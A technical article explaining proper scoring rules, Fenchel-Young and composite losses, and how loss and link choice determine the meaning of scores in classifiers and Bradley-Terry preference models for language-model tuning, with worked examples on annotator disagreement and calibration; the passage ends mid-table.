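# Proper scoring rules and Fenchel-Young losses for training preference and classification models

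## What a loss on comparisons has to achieve

Training a machine-learning model mostly means adjusting it to make a single number, the loss, as low as possible. The loss compares each output of the model with something that happened, such as an email turning out to be spam or a person preferring one of two chatbot answers. The choice of loss determines what the trained model's outputs mean. An output of 0.7 may be a fair estimate of how often the event occurs, or, with a different loss, it may show only which of two outcomes is more likely, not how likely it is.

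Two theories help to tell these cases apart. A proper scoring rule is a loss on a stated probability, and its average is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. A Fenchel-Young loss is generated by a convex function called the regulariser. Both theories apply to ordinary classifiers, and also to language models, because developers tune these models largely on human comparisons between pairs of answers.

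### One comparison

A training item has a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and the annotators disagreed about which was better.

The preference probability, η, is the chance that a random annotator prefers the first of two given responses. If 70% of all annotators would prefer the first response, then η = 0.7. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) defines the same quantity with the order of the responses reversed. For a classifier, η is the chance of the positive label given the input.

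We cannot observe η directly, because each label is a single draw. On the 70% pair, three labels in ten will favour the second response even if no annotator makes a mistake. Adding annotators reduces this noise slowly, and with ten of them the share who prefer the first response still has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Even this estimate needs data that are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, notes that few preference corpora keep each annotator's label.

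Annotators often disagree about pairs in datasets that include their individual labels. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Even after leaving out pairs on which people had only slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements came from differences of taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from prompts that can be interpreted in more than one way.

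Reports of annotation work usually give the rate at which two annotators agree, which is easily mistaken for η. On the 70% pair, two random annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally divisive, that rate would correspond to an η of about 0.84. In one corpus in *Whose Gold?*, two experts on the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, about as often as two coin flips would.

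The model's side of the item is simpler. It gives each response a score, and the score difference v is the score of the first response minus the score of the second. A margin loss φ depends on nothing else: the cost is φ(v) if the first response won and φ(−v) if it lost. Averaged over annotators, the expected loss on one pair is

C(v) = η φ(v) + (1 − η) φ(−v).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, based their analysis of binary classification on this expression. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training moves v towards the value that minimizes C(v), so we can infer most of what a loss achieves from that value.

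### Why a surrogate replaces the error count

The obvious choice of φ is the error count, or 0-1 loss, which is one if the model ranks the loser higher and zero otherwise. On the 70% pair, its expected value is 0.3 for every positive v and 0.7 for every negative v. No model can get below 0.3 on this pair because the annotators disagree.

The trouble is computational. The error count is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its slope never indicates which way to adjust the model. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) cites several proofs that minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard for some common kinds of model, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, one that is easy to minimise and stands in for the error count. The usual surrogates are convex, so that as a function of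 the score they have no false bottoms. (For a neural network the whole training problem is still not convex. The surrogate does at least supply a slope to follow.)

Two examples of surrogates are the logistic loss, φ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)), where log is the natural logarithm, and the hinge loss used in support vector machines, φ(v) = max(0, 1 − v). Their expected values on the 70% pair are as follows.

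| Score difference v | Expected errors | Expected logistic loss | Expected hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.70 | 1.013 | 1.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.613 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.949 | 1.20 |

The logistic loss is lowest at v = log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the hinge loss at v = 1. Both values are positive, so minimising either loss gives the higher score to the response that most people prefer. Both losses also penalise an exaggerated lead. At v = 3 the model makes no more errors than at v = 1, but its loss on the three annotators in ten who disagree with it is much larger.

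### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from scores to probabilities one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that has since found uses in sports rankings and chess ratings. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for language models, two responses with scores r₁ and r₂ have the preference probability

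η = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.85 into 70%, and a difference of 3 into 95%. The probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions on annotators that is sufficient for this to hold. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases, across random annotators, follows a standard logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian. The last condition is assumed as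 much for convenience as for psychological reasons. Replacing the logistic with a standard Gaussian gives Thurstone's older model, under which the 70% pair has a score difference of 0.52 instead of 0.85. A raw score difference therefore can't be interpreted as a probability without specifying the link, the function that connects the two.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of −log σ(score of winner − score of loser). This is the logistic loss again, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the step as binary classification. The input is the prompt with its two responses in order, the label is whether the first response won, and the classifier's score is v. Swapping the responses flips both the label and the sign of v. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise treat the Bradley-Terry probability as a class probability and put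 it into a loss from the theory of proper scoring rules. Results about losses for binary classifiers therefore also hold for preference models.

A Bradley-Terry model has to score each response separately and use the difference between the two scores as the score for the pair. An ordinary classifier does not have this restriction and may give any score to any input.

### What the scores are for

In one of the two main ways developers use the scores, a reward model outputs one score for each response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses whose scores are high after subtracting a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the model it started as. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

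Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues) has no separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the language model being trained to its probability under the reference model. Minimising the logistic loss on differences between these scores therefore trains the language model directly.

### Three aims

We can want three things from the scores. They should give the right winner on each pair, meaning v is positive exactly when η is above one half. They should also give the right probability on each pair. Finally, each response should have a single score that works for every pair it might appear in.

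Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly. Its purpose is to find good responses, so they accept any increasing transformation of the true reward and consider accurate probabilities unnecessary and potentially harder to learn. This is right for a system that samples several responses and keeps the one with the top score. But order does not seem to be enough for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum of that objective, the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times e^(v/β), where v is the difference in their scores. With β = 1, a score difference of 0.85 multiplies the reference model's odds on the 70% pair by 7/3. Doubling every score preserves the order of all responses but multiplies those odds by 5.4 instead, so training produces a different language model.

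Another reason to want probabilities is that a verdict alone cannot show whether a comparison is an even split, an 80/20 preference, or a settled matter. Li and colleagues, who study language models as judges of other models' answers, want a judge to distinguish these cases.

Whether a model can recover probabilities depends on the labels as well as the loss. Zhang and colleagues describe merging several annotators' labels by majority vote as standard practice. For the 70% pair, the majority favours the first response 78% of the time with three independent annotators, 84% with five, and almost always with a very large panel. A loss that recovers probabilities perfectly will then recover these higher figures instead of 70%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keep the split by using the share of annotators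 who preferred a response as a soft label.

Better labels may not be enough, however. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label. Both kinds favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Training should reach the minimiser of the expected loss, but a real network with finite data can stop somewhere else.

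Unlike the first two aims, the third constrains how pairs relate to each other. If response A beats B with probability 70% and B beats C with probability 70%, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which gives A an 84% chance of beating C. Real annotators' preferences may not follow this rule. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that takes both responses as input together can predict every winner and every probability correctly, but a model that gives each response a single score cannot even predict all three winners, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

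Each response's score also has to be estimated from very little evidence. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot arena, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score depends almost entirely on what the network has learned from other responses.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

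The literature uses the word "calibrated" both for losses and for models, and the two properties are distinct.

A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it separately at each input gives the more likely label. Bartlett and colleagues' formal definition requires that, for every η other than one half, the lowest attainable expected loss is strictly higher when v is restricted to zero or the wrong sign. The hinge loss meets this condition for every such η. On the 70% pair, for example, its lowest expected loss is 1 when v ≤ 0 and 0.6 without the restriction.

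A model is probability-calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. Calibration is a property of the model's outputs over a whole population of cases, whatever loss was used to train it.

The hinge loss has the first property but not the second. Bartlett and colleagues prove that its minimiser is +1 whenever η is above one half and −1 whenever η is below. A pair whose first response wins 70% of the time therefore gets the same score difference as one whose first response wins 90% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of each and a sigmoid converts score differences to probabilities, the model predicts 73% for every pair, while the first response wins 80% of the time overall. Mapping a score difference of 1 to 80% would restore calibration on this mixture, but the model would still give both kinds of pair the same probability.

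A model with calibrated probabilities can still pick the wrong winner. Suppose the longer response has a preference probability of 0.7 on three quarters of all pairs and 0.3 on the remaining quarter, and a model's only input is which response is longer. If the model always gives the longer response 60%, it is perfectly probability-calibrated, because longer responses win 60% of comparisons. But on a quarter of the pairs, it picks the response that is less likely to be preferred. Training this model with the logistic loss would lead to the same 60%. The logistic loss is classification-calibrated, but that guarantee covers each input separately, and a model that receives only length cannot distinguish these pairs.

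## Proper scoring rules: losses that reward true probabilities

In the length example, training with the logistic loss leads the model to predict 60%, even though no label contains that number, because the average loss over many labels is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency of wins. A loss on predicted probabilities with this property is called proper. The idea comes from grading weather forecasters.

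### Proper and improper losses

Suppose a model states a probability p that the first response wins. Write ℓ₁(p) for its loss if the first response does win and ℓ₀(p) for its loss if it doesn't. When the true preference probability is η, the expected loss is

L(p, η) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p).

The loss is proper if, for every η, stating p = η minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if p = η is always the only minimiser. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the same definition in terms of rewards, so the forecaster maximises a score instead of minimising a loss. Reinforcement learning can use the reward form directly.

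Here are three candidates on the 70% pair, for a model that states the truth, one that exaggerates, and one that claims certainty.

| Loss | ℓ₁(p) | ℓ₀(p) | Expected loss at p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log p | −log(1 − p) | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite |
| Squared (Brier) loss | (1 − p)² | p² | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 1 − p | p | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

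Log loss and Brier loss rise when the model overstates the probability, while absolute error falls. For any true probability η and prediction p, the slope of the expected log loss is −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = η. The expected Brier loss is η(1 − η) + (p − η)², so it too is lowest only at p = η. But the expected absolute error on the 70% pair is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls steadily until p = 1. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to assign probability 1 to the majority choice in every pair that has one.

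Absolute error doesn't reward the true probability because it measures the distance to the label, which is always 0 or 1. The average absolute distance to a set of labels is smallest at their median, which is 1 on the 70% pair, while the average squared distance is smallest at their mean, 0.7.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared loss at the U.S. Weather Bureau because forecasters were "playing the system" by forecasting what would score well instead of what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those in the table. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.42, and one who says 20% every time scores 0.44. This shows that the observed frequency is the best constant forecast, but it doesn't fully prove properness.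 Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the proof for the log loss.

Border also points out that the definition assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. People who dislike risk don't fit this assumption, but training that minimises an average loss satisfies it by construction. Gneiting and Raftery add that if the score is strictly proper and the model can represent the true distribution, the parameters with the best average score should approach the true ones as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the logarithmic score.

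A proper loss stays proper if we multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* calls the resulting problem equivalent to the original. Multiplying the loss by a factor that depends on the outcome does not preserve properness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that if positive and negative cases have weights w₁ and w₀, the stated probability that minimizes expected loss is w₁η / (w₁η + w₀(1 − η)), where η is the true probability of a positive case. For example, suppose a developer doubles the log loss on positive cases because missing one has serious consequences. The weights are then 2 and 1, and a model that has learned η = 0.7 perfectly will state 82%.

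Anyone who knows the weights can undo this distortion. A cutoff of one half on the weighted model gives the same decisions as a cutoff of one third on the unweighted model. Gans still argues for training without weights and applying the costs afterwards, because weighting can change what the model learns as well as the probabilities it outputs. His result requires a condition on how much the weighted loss rewards extra information, and it can fail when the people using the probabilities don't apply the right cutoff.

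Skill scores have a similar fault. Meteorologists use them to compare forecasts made in different climates, dividing the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. The divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, though, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

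### The tangent-line picture

A plot of expected loss against the true probability η shows which losses are proper. For a fixed stated probability, such as p = 0.9, the expected loss is a straight line in η. Under the Brier loss, this line falls from 0.81 at η = 0, where the first response never wins, to 0.01 at η = 1, where it always wins. Every other stated probability has its own line.

Let H(η) be the height of the lowest of these lines at η, which is the lowest expected loss that any statement can attain. The lower edge of a family of straight lines can bend only downwards, so H is concave for every loss.

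If the loss is proper, the line for the statement p touches H at η = p. It can't pass below H anywhere, so it must be a tangent to H at that point. The height and slope of H at p determine the tangent, and the heights of the tangent at the two edges are the two losses:

ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p)

ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − p H′(p).

The argument also runs backwards. Draw any concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1 and define the losses by these formulas. The tangents to a concave curve never pass below it, so no statement can beat p = η, and the loss is proper. It is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches, since each tangent then touches at a single point. (Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without passing below it will do.)

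This is the Savage representation, named after Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities. According to Border, John McCarthy stated essentially the same result in 1956 without a proof. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised it with convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version that covers almost any kind of outcome.

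If H(η) = η(1 − η), its slope is 1 − 2η, and the first formula gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)², the Brier loss. If H is instead Shannon's entropy, H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, its slope is log((1 − η)/η), and the same formula gives −log p, the log loss. For this reason statisticians call H a generalised entropy. It measures how unpredictable the outcome remains for someone who knows η.

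The picture also shows what a wrong statement costs. The regret, which is the expected loss minus the lowest attainable one, is the vertical gap between the tangent at p and the curve at η:

L(p, η) − H(η) = H(p) + (η − p) H′(p) − H(η).

The gap between a curve and its tangent is a Bregman divergence, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. (The usual definition starts from a convex function, which here is −H.) For the Brier loss, the tangent at 0.9 has height 0.25 above η = 0.7 and the arch has height 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the squared distance (0.9 − 0.7)². For the log loss, the gap is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154, which equals

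η log(η/p) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − p)),

the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from information theory. Zhou and colleagues note that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model in reinforcement learning is this divergence too, and they generalise it to the regret of any proper loss.

A Bregman divergence need not be symmetric. Under the log loss, the regret is 0.154 for stating 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, but only 0.116 for stating 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9. Savage found that with two outcomes, a symmetric regret must be a multiple of the squared distance. Averaging the regret over many cases also gives a way to separate a model's miscalibration from its failure to tell cases apart.

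For absolute error, the lines in the picture have a tent-shaped lower edge that rises to one half in the middle. The line for p = 0.7 touches this edge only at the peak, so stating 70% is optimal only when the truth is 50%, and in that case every other statement is just as good. The error count has the same lowest expected loss. It is proper, because stating the truth always favours the more likely outcome, but not strictly proper, because stating 51% or 99% on the 70% pair does just as well as stating 70%.

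### A loss as a mixture of decisions

There are as many proper losses as there are concave curves. To see what choosing between them means, consider someone who acts only if the stated probability exceeds a threshold c. Suppose acting needlessly incurs a loss of c, and failing to act when needed incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the true probability is η, the expected loss is (1 − η)c from acting and η(1 − c) from not acting. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when η is above c, so c is the optimal threshold for these losses.

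The cost of this decision is itself a proper loss, though a crude one, because it depends only on which side of c the statement falls. A weighted mixture of such losses over all thresholds is also proper. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, the mixture is

ℓ₁(p) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds from p to 1

ℓ₀(p) = ∫ c w(c) dc, over thresholds from 0 to p.

The mistakes are failures to act at thresholds above p when the first response wins, and actions taken at thresholds below p when it loses. Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, under mild conditions, every proper loss on two outcomes is such a mixture, up to a constant for each outcome. Where H is smooth, the weight is its curvature, w(c) = −H″(c). The loss is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

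The Brier loss has weight 2 at every threshold c, and integrating 2(1 − c) from p to 1 gives (1 − p)². The log loss has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. The error count has all its weight at c = 0.5.

The regret on the 70% pair is the extra expected loss from wrong decisions, weighted across thresholds. A model that states 0.9 leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds c between 0.7 and 0.9, where the mistake adds c − 0.7 to the expected loss. Integrating this extra loss with the Brier weight gives 0.04 again.

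If a model is flexible enough to match every η exactly, the weights make no difference, as long as the loss is strictly proper. They matter when it cannot. For example, a model with one adjustable number θ might assign a score difference of θ to the 70% pair and 2θ to a second pair, on which 99% of annotators agree, and use a sigmoid to turn both into probabilities. Matching the first pair requires θ = 0.85, and matching the second requires θ = 2.30. Minimising the total log loss over the two pairs gives θ ≈ 1.38 and probabilities of 80% and 94%. Minimising the total Brier loss gives θ ≈ 1.19 and probabilities of 77% and 91%. Both losses are strictly proper, but the log loss produces a larger error on the 70% pair and a smaller error on the 99% pair than the Brier loss does.

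Choosing a proper loss therefore means choosing which probabilities have to be accurate. A developer who will keep only pairs with at least 80% agreement has reason to put extra weight around 0.8. When nobody knows how the probabilities will be used, spreading the weight widely seems safer, but the developer still has to decide how much to put near 0 and 1.

### Confident mistakes

The weight near 0 and 1 determines how large the loss for a confident mistake can be. A third example, the spherical score, is a reward equal to the stated probability of the outcome that occurred, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Subtracting it from one gives a loss. The table shows each loss as a function of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

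| Probability given to what happened | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The Brier and spherical losses never exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. Of the three, the spherical loss gives middle thresholds the most weight relative to the ends, with about 2.8 times as much weight at one half as at 0 or 1.

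The log loss has no upper limit, which is a weakness when some labels are wrong. If a model correctly gives a response a 99.9% chance of winning and an annotator clicks the wrong button, the log loss on that label is about ten times what it would have been for a 50% prediction. The Brier loss is only about four times as large. A few such errors can therefore strongly influence a fit that uses the log loss. However, if annotators regularly click the wrong button, η includes those errors, and the model's 99.9% was too high.

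A bounded loss has the opposite weakness: it barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose an event happens once in a hundred cases and the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. Under the log loss the regret is 0.036, nearly a quarter of the regret for stating 0.9 on the 70% pair. Under the Brier loss it is 0.0001, about a four-hundredth of the Brier regret on that pair. Whether confusing 1% with 0.01% should be penalized heavily depends on the use. For a classifier that screens for rare but dangerous requests, that difference may be the only one that matters. A reward model trained on questions of taste should seldom give probabilities this extreme.

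### More than two outcomes

Everything so far carries over to a choice among several outcomes, such as which of three responses an annotator likes best. The curve H becomes a concave surface over all the ways to divide the probability, and tangent planes replace tangent lines. With more than two outcomes, the log loss still depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, but Brier's sum of squared errors also depends on how the model divided the rest. Suppose the model gives three responses 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the annotator prefers the first. The log loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357 however the model divided the other 0.3. The Brier loss is 0.14 for this division, but it would be 0.18 if the model had put the whole 0.3 on the second response.

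With three or more outcomes, the log loss is the only strictly proper loss of this kind, apart from rescaling and added constants. Border sets the result as an exercise, and a short argument proves it for smooth losses. Let the loss be f(pᵢ) when outcome i occurs, and let the true probabilities be q₁, q₂, q₃. The expected loss is the sum of the terms qᵢ f(pᵢ), and properness requires it to be lowest at p = q. Moving a sliver of probability from outcome j to outcome i must therefore leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, which means that

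qᵢ f′(qᵢ) = qⱼ f′(qⱼ).

A third outcome can take the remaining probability, so this equation must hold for any two positive numbers that add up to less than one. Two numbers between 0 and 1 with a larger sum can both be compared with the same third number close to zero. So t f′(t) has the same value, −a, for every t between 0 and 1. Then f′(t) = −a/t, and f(t) is −a log t plus a constant.

The argument needs a third outcome, so it fails when there are only two. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the equation relates only t and 1 − t. The Brier loss satisfies it, since both sides equal −2t(1 − t). The probability of one outcome also determines the probability of the other, so every loss on pairs depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. This result therefore gives no reason to prefer the log loss for pairwise preferences.

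It is also not obvious that a loss should ignore how the model divided the remaining probability. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo's argument that only the probability placed on or very near the truth should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They call this debatable, because atmospheric scientists have wanted to give credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast that put most of its probability on 19 is better than one that put it on 5. Answers to a prompt can be near misses too, since an annotator's second choice may be almost as good as the first.

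The one-against-rest construction gives other losses with much of the same simplicity. Treat each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, apply any proper loss for two outcomes to each question, and add up the results. If outcome k occurs, the total is

ℓ₁(pₖ) plus the sum of ℓ₀(pⱼ) over all the other outcomes j.

Each term has its lowest expected value when its own probability is correct, so the true probabilities minimise every term at once and the sum is proper. The sum is strictly proper if the two-outcome loss is. This does not contradict the uniqueness result, because the sum also depends on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, although each of those probabilities has its own term.

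With the squared loss, the construction gives Brier's original score. With the log loss, it gives −log pₖ minus the sum of log(1 − pⱼ) over the other outcomes, which is 0.685 in the example with three responses. The lowest expected value of this log version is Shannon's entropy plus the sum of −(1 − qᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) over all outcomes. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex* calls this sum extropy. Entropy and extropy are equal for two outcomes, where the construction doubles the ordinary log loss, but differ for three or more.

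The construction also works if the stated probabilities don't add up to one. A model can then have a separate yes-or-no output for each outcome, and with enough data and flexibility the outputs will add up to one because the true probabilities do. The ordinary log loss requires the constraint because it doesn't penalize probability placed on outcomes that did not occur. Without the constraint, a model could give every outcome a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero.

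## From score to probability: links and composite losses

A proper loss applies to a probability, but a preference model produces a score difference, which can be any real number. A link is an increasing function ψ that turns a probability into a score, and its inverse turns the score back into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the link is the log-odds, ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and its inverse is the sigmoid.

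Putting the inverse link inside a proper loss gives a composite loss, which accepts raw scores. The loss on a score difference v is

λ₁(v) = ℓ₁(ψ⁻¹(v)) if the first response wins

λ₀(v) = ℓ₀(ψ⁻¹(v)) if it loses.

With the log loss and the sigmoid, λ₁(v) = −log σ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)), which is the logistic loss.

If the underlying loss is strictly proper, the expected composite loss is lowest at v = ψ(η), the score that converts back to the true probability. Reid and Williamson (2010) developed the main theory of these losses in *Composite Binary Losses*. They show that the regret is still a Bregman divergence between η and the probability ψ⁻¹(v), so the regret for a given wrong probability is the same under every link. A model flexible enough to score every pair separately therefore loses nothing, in principle, from a change of link.

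The link does matter once something constrains the scores. In the earlier chain, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. Suppose nobody compared A with C. If each response has a single score, A leads C by 2ψ(0.7). A's chance of beating C is then 84% under the log-odds link, as before, but 85% under Thurstone's Gaussian link and 90% under the linear link v = 2p − 1. All three links fit the two observed comparisons perfectly, so choosing one means making an assumption about annotators that only labels on A against C could test.

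### The canonical link and convexity

The slope of the expected loss shows how a proper loss and a link combine. Changing the stated probability p changes the expected loss at the rate (p − η)w(p), where w is the weight that the loss puts on each decision threshold. Changing the score moves p at the rate 1/ψ′(p). The slope with respect to the score is the product,

dL/dv = (p − η) · w(p)/ψ′(p), where p = ψ⁻¹(v).

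The sign of the expected loss's derivative with respect to the score depends only on whether p is above or below η. Its size depends on the ratio of w to ψ′, which the canonical link makes equal to one by setting ψ′(p) = w(p). The term "canonical link" comes from generalised linear models, and *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) extended it to all proper losses. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) points out that a composite loss with its canonical link corresponds to what older machine learning work calls a matching loss.

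Since w is the curvature −H″, the canonical score is −H′(p), up to a constant. This is the negative of the tangent line's slope from the previous section. It also equals ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p), the model's extra loss if the first response lost instead of winning. For the log loss, this is log p − log(1 − p), the log-odds. For the Brier loss, it is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, the linear link. Substituting p = (1 + v)/2 into (1 − p)² gives (1 − v)²/4, a quarter of the ordinary squared loss on scores.

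With the canonical link, the slope of the loss in the score v on a single label is the predicted probability minus the outcome, or p − 1 if the first response won and p if it lost. Because p rises with v, this slope never decreases, so the loss is convex in the score. This holds for every proper loss used with its canonical link.

Other links may or may not preserve convexity. Reid and Williamson prove that a strictly proper loss with a smooth weight and link is convex for both outcomes exactly when

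−1/p ≤ w′(p)/w(p) − ψ″(p)/ψ′(p) ≤ 1/(1 − p)

for every p between 0 and 1. The middle expression is zero for the canonical link. For the Brier loss with the log-odds link it is 1/p − 1/(1 − p), which satisfies both inequalities only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

This failure affects anyone who puts a sigmoid on a model's output and trains it with the Brier loss. If the model gives the eventual winner a probability of 0.001, the slope of the loss is about 0.002, compared with 0.999 for the logistic loss. Training will therefore barely correct the model's worst mistakes, but an annotator's wrong click will also barely disturb a good model. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists this combination, as the Savage loss, among the classification losses that could yield new preference training methods, and mentions its robustness to outliers. The paper's table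 describes its entries as convex losses, but this one is concave for v below −0.69.

It is less clear how much convexity matters here. The expected loss on one pair still has a single minimum, because the slope changes sign only at p = η, but a sum over many pairs that share parameters can have several. Neural networks have that problem with any loss, and Zhou and colleagues argue that preference optimisation can work with non-convex losses too. The vanishing slope seems to be the bigger problem in practice.

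Convexity does not require the canonical link either. The exponential loss, φ(v) = e^(−v), comes from boosting, a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. Buja and colleagues show that it combines the proper loss ℓ₁(p) = √((1 − p)/p) with a link equal to half the log-odds. This link is not canonical, but e^(−v) is still convex. The weight on threshold c is ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2), which equals the log loss's weight at c = 0.5 and is about five times the log loss's weight at c = 0.99. Buja and colleagues think boosting works despite this emphasis on extreme probabilities. They consider it harmless in very flexible models and no improvement on the log loss in linear ones.

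For a classifier with more than two classes, the score is a vector. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) defines the canonical link for this case using the gradient of H instead of its slope. With the log loss, the inverse link is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum.

### Reading a probability from a margin loss

Developers often start from the other end. They choose a margin loss φ for its shape, and the choice fixes a link whether or not they had one in mind. To find it, set the derivative of the expected loss ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v) to zero. This gives ηφ′(v) = (1 − η)φ′(−v), and solving for η gives the probability that corresponds to a score difference v:

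p = φ′(−v) / (φ′(v) + φ′(−v)).

When 70% of labels prefer one item in a pair, those labels push the score difference v up and the other 30% push it down. The expected loss is lowest where the two pushes balance, so the loss must be 7/3 times as steep at −v as at v.

Reid and Williamson prove that a differentiable margin loss is a proper composite loss only if its inverse link is this formula. Unless the loss has flat stretches, any other conversion from scores to probabilities is inconsistent with training. The formula must also increase with v, or different probabilities would share a score.

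The table applies it to six losses, and the last column shows the error from using a sigmoid regardless of the loss. One of the six comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of direct preference optimisation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes the IPO loss as (v − 1/(2τ))², where τ is a positive constant and v is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of trained to reference probability, without the factor β.

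| Loss | φ(v) | Minimiser on the 70% pair | Correct reading of v | Sigmoid of the minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−v)) | 0.847 | σ(v) | 0.70 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | 0.424 | σ(2v) | 0.60 |
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 0.4 | (1 + v)/2 | 0.60 |
| IPO | (v − 1/(2τ))² | 0.2/τ, so 2 at τ = 0.1 | 1/2 + τv | 0.88 |
| Logistic with margin 1 | log(1 + e^(1−v)) | 1.431 | σ(1 + v) / (σ(1 + v) + σ(1 − v)) | 0.81 |
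| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | 1 | none | 0.73 |

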